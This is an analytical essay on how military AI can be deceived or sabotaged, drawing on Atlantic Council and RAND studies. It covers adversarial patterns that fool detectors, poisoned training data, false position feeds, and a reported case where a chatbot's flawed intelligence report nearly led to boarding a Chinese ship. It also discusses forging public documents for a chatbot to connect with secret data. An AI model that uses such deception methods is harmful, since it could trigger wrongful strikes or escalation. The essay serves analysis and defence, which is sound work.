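In March 2026, the Atlantic Council published a study by Dominika Kunertova, produced with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It draws on documents, interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, and concludes that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. Enemies will still steal, corrupt, jam and destroy. But the consequences grow as commanders depend more on AI, because interference could leave them unable to see, decide or act under pressure. In the future the study considers most plausible, good cybersecurity habits and reliable power supplies keep the problem manageable.

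The workshop participants imagined a fast AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses. They usually put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwave weapons. They regarded sanctions as a slower tool and rejected using a nuclear weapon over NATO territory to disable electronics. They thought escalation would depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether the attacker had used AI. But they also thought that AI's speed and opacity could make it easier to escalate by mistake.

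The weaknesses are new in kind compared with ordinary cyber risks, but not compared with older forms of deception, such as the dummy tanks armies have used for generations. A patterned net works without anyone breaking into a computer system, so an army that left the whole problem to its network-security staff would probably miss it.

### A danger between states

*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office by the European branch of the research institute RAND, deals with strategic stability, which broadly means that rival states have little reason to start or escalate a war. It analyses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical infrastructure could upset that stability. In a scenario study, analysts typically imagine an event and work out how each side might interpret it and respond. This can reveal a route to war that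 planners had overlooked, but five imagined cases can't show how likely that route is.

RAND found that if a rival believes it can disable Britain's AI systems, it may take British promises to defend an ally less seriously, and so may the ally. The finding covers perceived as well as actual vulnerability, so a false rumour could do damage, and Britain might be unable to disprove it without revealing how its weapons performed in tests.

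RAND also warns that an attack on the AI in a conventional system could accidentally affect nuclear command, because some communications networks carry both conventional and nuclear orders. The victim might then mistake a limited attack for the start of a nuclear one.

The researchers want governments to prepare for this by agreeing on red lines, response options and ways to communicate with rivals during a crisis. They also recommend fallback systems and a review after every significant attack.

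### Would an enemy bother?

These weaknesses matter less if simpler methods work better. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, also a RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI were infeasible, because the attacker would need too much knowledge of the model or had no practical way to deliver the attack. Ordinary methods were often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

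Fooling sensors can be cheap. During the Vietnam War, communist soldiers hung bags of urine near American sensors designed to smell people and played recordings of trucks next to microphones, which drew bombers to empty jungle.

Adversarial patterns have a high fixed cost because someone has to develop them. Suppose a net costs $500 per vehicle, while an equally effective adversarial pattern costs $50 to print and $500,000 to develop. For $N$ vehicles, the pattern is cheaper only if

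$$500{,}000 + 50N < 500N, \quad\text{so}\quad N > 1{,}111$$

An army with 100 vehicles would pay $5,050 per vehicle for the pattern, ten times the price of a net. It would pay the development cost again whenever the enemy changed its detector enough to defeat the pattern. But the pattern could be well worth its price if thousands of enemy drones use the same detector for years.

The experts whom the Atlantic Council consulted seem to agree that enemies will prefer simpler methods. They did not list adversarial patches among the most likely attacks on military AI, which they thought were blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories.

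However, Zhang and colleagues studied only attacks that hide objects. A net can't make a drone attack a bus. An enemy who wants that result, perhaps to discredit the army that owns the drone, might consider a more expensive attack worthwhile.

### Are people harder to deceive?

People have always fallen for deception in war. In 1944, an American unit of 1,100 men impersonated much larger formations with inflatable tanks, recorded sounds and false radio traffic. People also make serious mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter jet for an anti-ship missile and shot it down. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, almost five minutes passed after the first report of the engagement before the officer on watch gave any order to stop.

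The experts in the Atlantic Council study even ranked people as the most vulnerable part of military AI, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power. But they were thinking of phishing, manipulation, bias and the loss of skills, and a person who falls for phishing may still be very good at telling a bus from a tank.

People and detectors tend to fail in different ways, which is the best reason to use both, as long as the operator has the time and independent evidence to overrule the detector.

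### One flaw in a hundred drones

EFF warns that someone who can take over one drone may be able to take over all the others that run the same code. A shared weakness can be dangerous even if it doesn't raise the average number of failures, because it makes the failures happen together.

If each of 100 drones has a 5% chance of failing, five fail on average. If they fail independently, the chance that 20 or more fail is about one in ten million. If they all share one flaw and the enemy has a 5% chance of finding it, the average is still five, but the chance of losing the whole fleet is one in 20.

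Most real fleets are somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the standard deviation of the number of failures among $N$ drones is

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)\,\big(1+(N-1)\rho\big)}$$

For these 100 drones, the standard deviation of the number that fail is 2.2 if failures are independent, 7.2 if they have a correlation of only 0.1, and 21.8 if all the drones fail together. A commander can plan for losing a few drones every day, but not for losing all of them on the day of an offensive.

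Ordinary software has the same problem. According to EFF, malware called Mirai took over video cameras and home routers in 2016 and used them to cause outages of roughly two hours at PayPal, GitHub and other services. Human crews also share training and false beliefs, but they differ more from one another than copies of a file do, and a crew that discovers a trick can warn the others by radio.

If half the drones in a fleet run a sufficiently different detector, one flaw is less likely to disable them all. But the army then has to test and maintain two models, and an enemy has two chances to find a flaw that affects at least part of the fleet.

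### Does attack or defence gain?

Saltini argues that attackers often need less expertise and fewer resources than the people who design and train the AI. Making a system more resilient often reduces its performance, and fixing one weakness may worsen another. These points support RAND's finding that such attacks may favour the offence. Zhang and colleagues, however, found the attacker's task much harder, at least for hiding objects. Both views can be right, because much depends on whether the attacker has the model's weights.

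The word "offence" can also be misleading, because the side attacking the AI may not be the side that started the war. Which side gains more from these weaknesses depends on how much each needs its learned models. For example, decoys and patterned nets help an invaded country protect its vehicles from the invader's autonomous drones. The invader can exploit the same kinds of weakness if the invaded country relies on AI to detect the invasion or aim its air defences.

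These flaws may favour whoever strikes first, because an update can remove a flaw before it is used. Suppose a government knows of a flaw in its rival's drones, and each monthly update has a 10% chance of removing it. The chance that the flaw still exists after six months is $0.9^6$, or 53%, and after a year it is 28%. A government that already expects a war would then have a reason to start it sooner. More frequent updates remove flaws sooner, but they also increase the pressure to use a flaw quickly.

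### Malfunction or sabotage?

Imagine a ceasefire between two countries, A and B. One of A's strike drones attacks a police truck on B's side of the border and kills six officers. A's government says it didn't order the strike. The drone may have mistaken the truck for an armoured vehicle in the snow, or someone may have fed the drone a false position, painted the truck or poisoned the detector's training data.

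A's analysts start out thinking that a malfunction is five times as likely as sabotage. They then find that the detector's score for the truck jumped from 0.2 to 0.9 within a second. Suppose this happens in 80% of sabotage cases and 20% of malfunctions. Bayes' rule shows how the evidence should change the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sabotage}\mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{malfunction}\mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{sabotage})}{P(\text{malfunction})}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}$$

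The odds of sabotage rise from 1:5 to 4:5, or from 17% to 44%. A minister who already suspected the enemy and started at 2:1 ends up at 8:1, or 89%. Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether the strike was probably sabotage.

Even if the strike was caused by sabotage, A doesn't know who was responsible. RAND warns that attacks on AI are becoming available to non-state groups, one of which might want the ceasefire to fail. If there is a 60% chance that a saboteur worked for B's government, the minister's probability that B was behind the strike is 0.89 × 0.6, or about 53%, which is a poor basis for retaliation.

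B, meanwhile, has to decide whether A is lying, which is hard because a real malfunction and a deliberate strike with a ready excuse could look the same to B. A could publish the drone's recordings, but these might help B design attacks on the detector. A could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the recordings within the hour and later show the recordings to a neutral investigator. The hash would prove only that A hadn't changed the recordings after publishing it.

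The advice to governments conflicts on this point. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO make its sensitive AI systems a black box that adversaries can't explain, while RAND recommends clear red lines and channels of communication with rivals. A government can hide a detector's design and still talk to its rivals, but the more it hides, the harder it will be to convince them that a strike was an accident. The Atlantic Council also wants NATO to delegate authority in advance for crises when time is short. Delegation avoids paralysis, but it could let an officer retaliate before investigators have recovered the drone.

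People can settle on a cause long before there is evidence for it. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that critics quickly blamed AI after an American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people in 2026, but that his sources blamed people. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had taken the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Neither explanation involves sabotage.

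### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The story comes from CNN, where Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published it on 18 September. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays this sequence of events:

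1. An analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest, which came from a special operations command in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other.
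4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.
5. Officials examined the report more closely, discovered the error and stopped the operation.

Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had moved towards an interception, but CNN quotes only one of them as saying that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says, more cautiously, that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. That article and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* both rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm the story. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, which couldn't find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a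 commercial product.

None of these accounts mentions tampering. As far as anyone has shown, the incident was an error by a decision-support system, software that advises people but doesn't control a weapon. It isn't evidence that someone has deceived an autonomous weapon or that enemies are attacking military AI.

The incident does show how such an attack might work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* cites it as an example of the risk of mixing secret intelligence with commercial and public data. An enemy who can't reach the secret data could plant forged documents in public sources and hope that a chatbot will connect them to it.

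The case partly supports each of the three positions. As the Atlantic Council would expect, a person made the chatbot's error worse by passing it on, though other people also caught it. The error occurred in intelligence work, where EFF advised against using machine learning. As RAND fears, a mistake that no enemy caused brought armed personnel close to boarding a ship from another nuclear power.

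### Who answers for the harm?

If an enemy tricks a drone into hitting a bus, the enemy shares the blame and may have committed a crime. But international law allows many ruses, including camouflage and decoys. Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which includes pretending to have protected status, for instance by displaying a red cross, to kill or capture an opponent. The protocol defines perfidy in terms of betraying an adversary's confidence, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a pattern that only a detector would classify as a red cross.

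A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when a machine chose the target, but a strike that hits civilians isn't automatically unlawful. If the commander took all feasible precautions and the enemy still fooled the drone, the victims may have no legal right to compensation, though a government can still choose to pay them.

Prosecutors would normally have to show that the commander meant to attack civilians or knew that the strike would hit them, although some courts have also accepted recklessness. A commander who was honestly deceived would rarely be guilty under that standard, but might still face discipline for carelessness. Much would depend on what the commander knew before launch. Enemy deception is a weak excuse if a red team had already reported the weakness, or if the enemy had captured the same model a month earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led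 the Pentagon's AI centre, told the LA Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

A supplier that knowingly passed off an unapproved model as the approved one should be held responsible. If it delivered exactly the model the military had tested and accepted, the people who approved the model share the responsibility. Investigators may be unable to tell which happened without signed files and training records.

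Accountability is hard to establish even when people decide to fire. The Navy's investigation found that the Gettysburg captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", but The Washington Times (2025) reports that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report doesn't indicate whether the Navy removed him for cause. According to Air Force Times, officials declined to specify what other action they had taken. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, investigators would have no operator to question about the choice of target, so they would need records made before launch showing who approved the model, the threshold, the target list and the mission.
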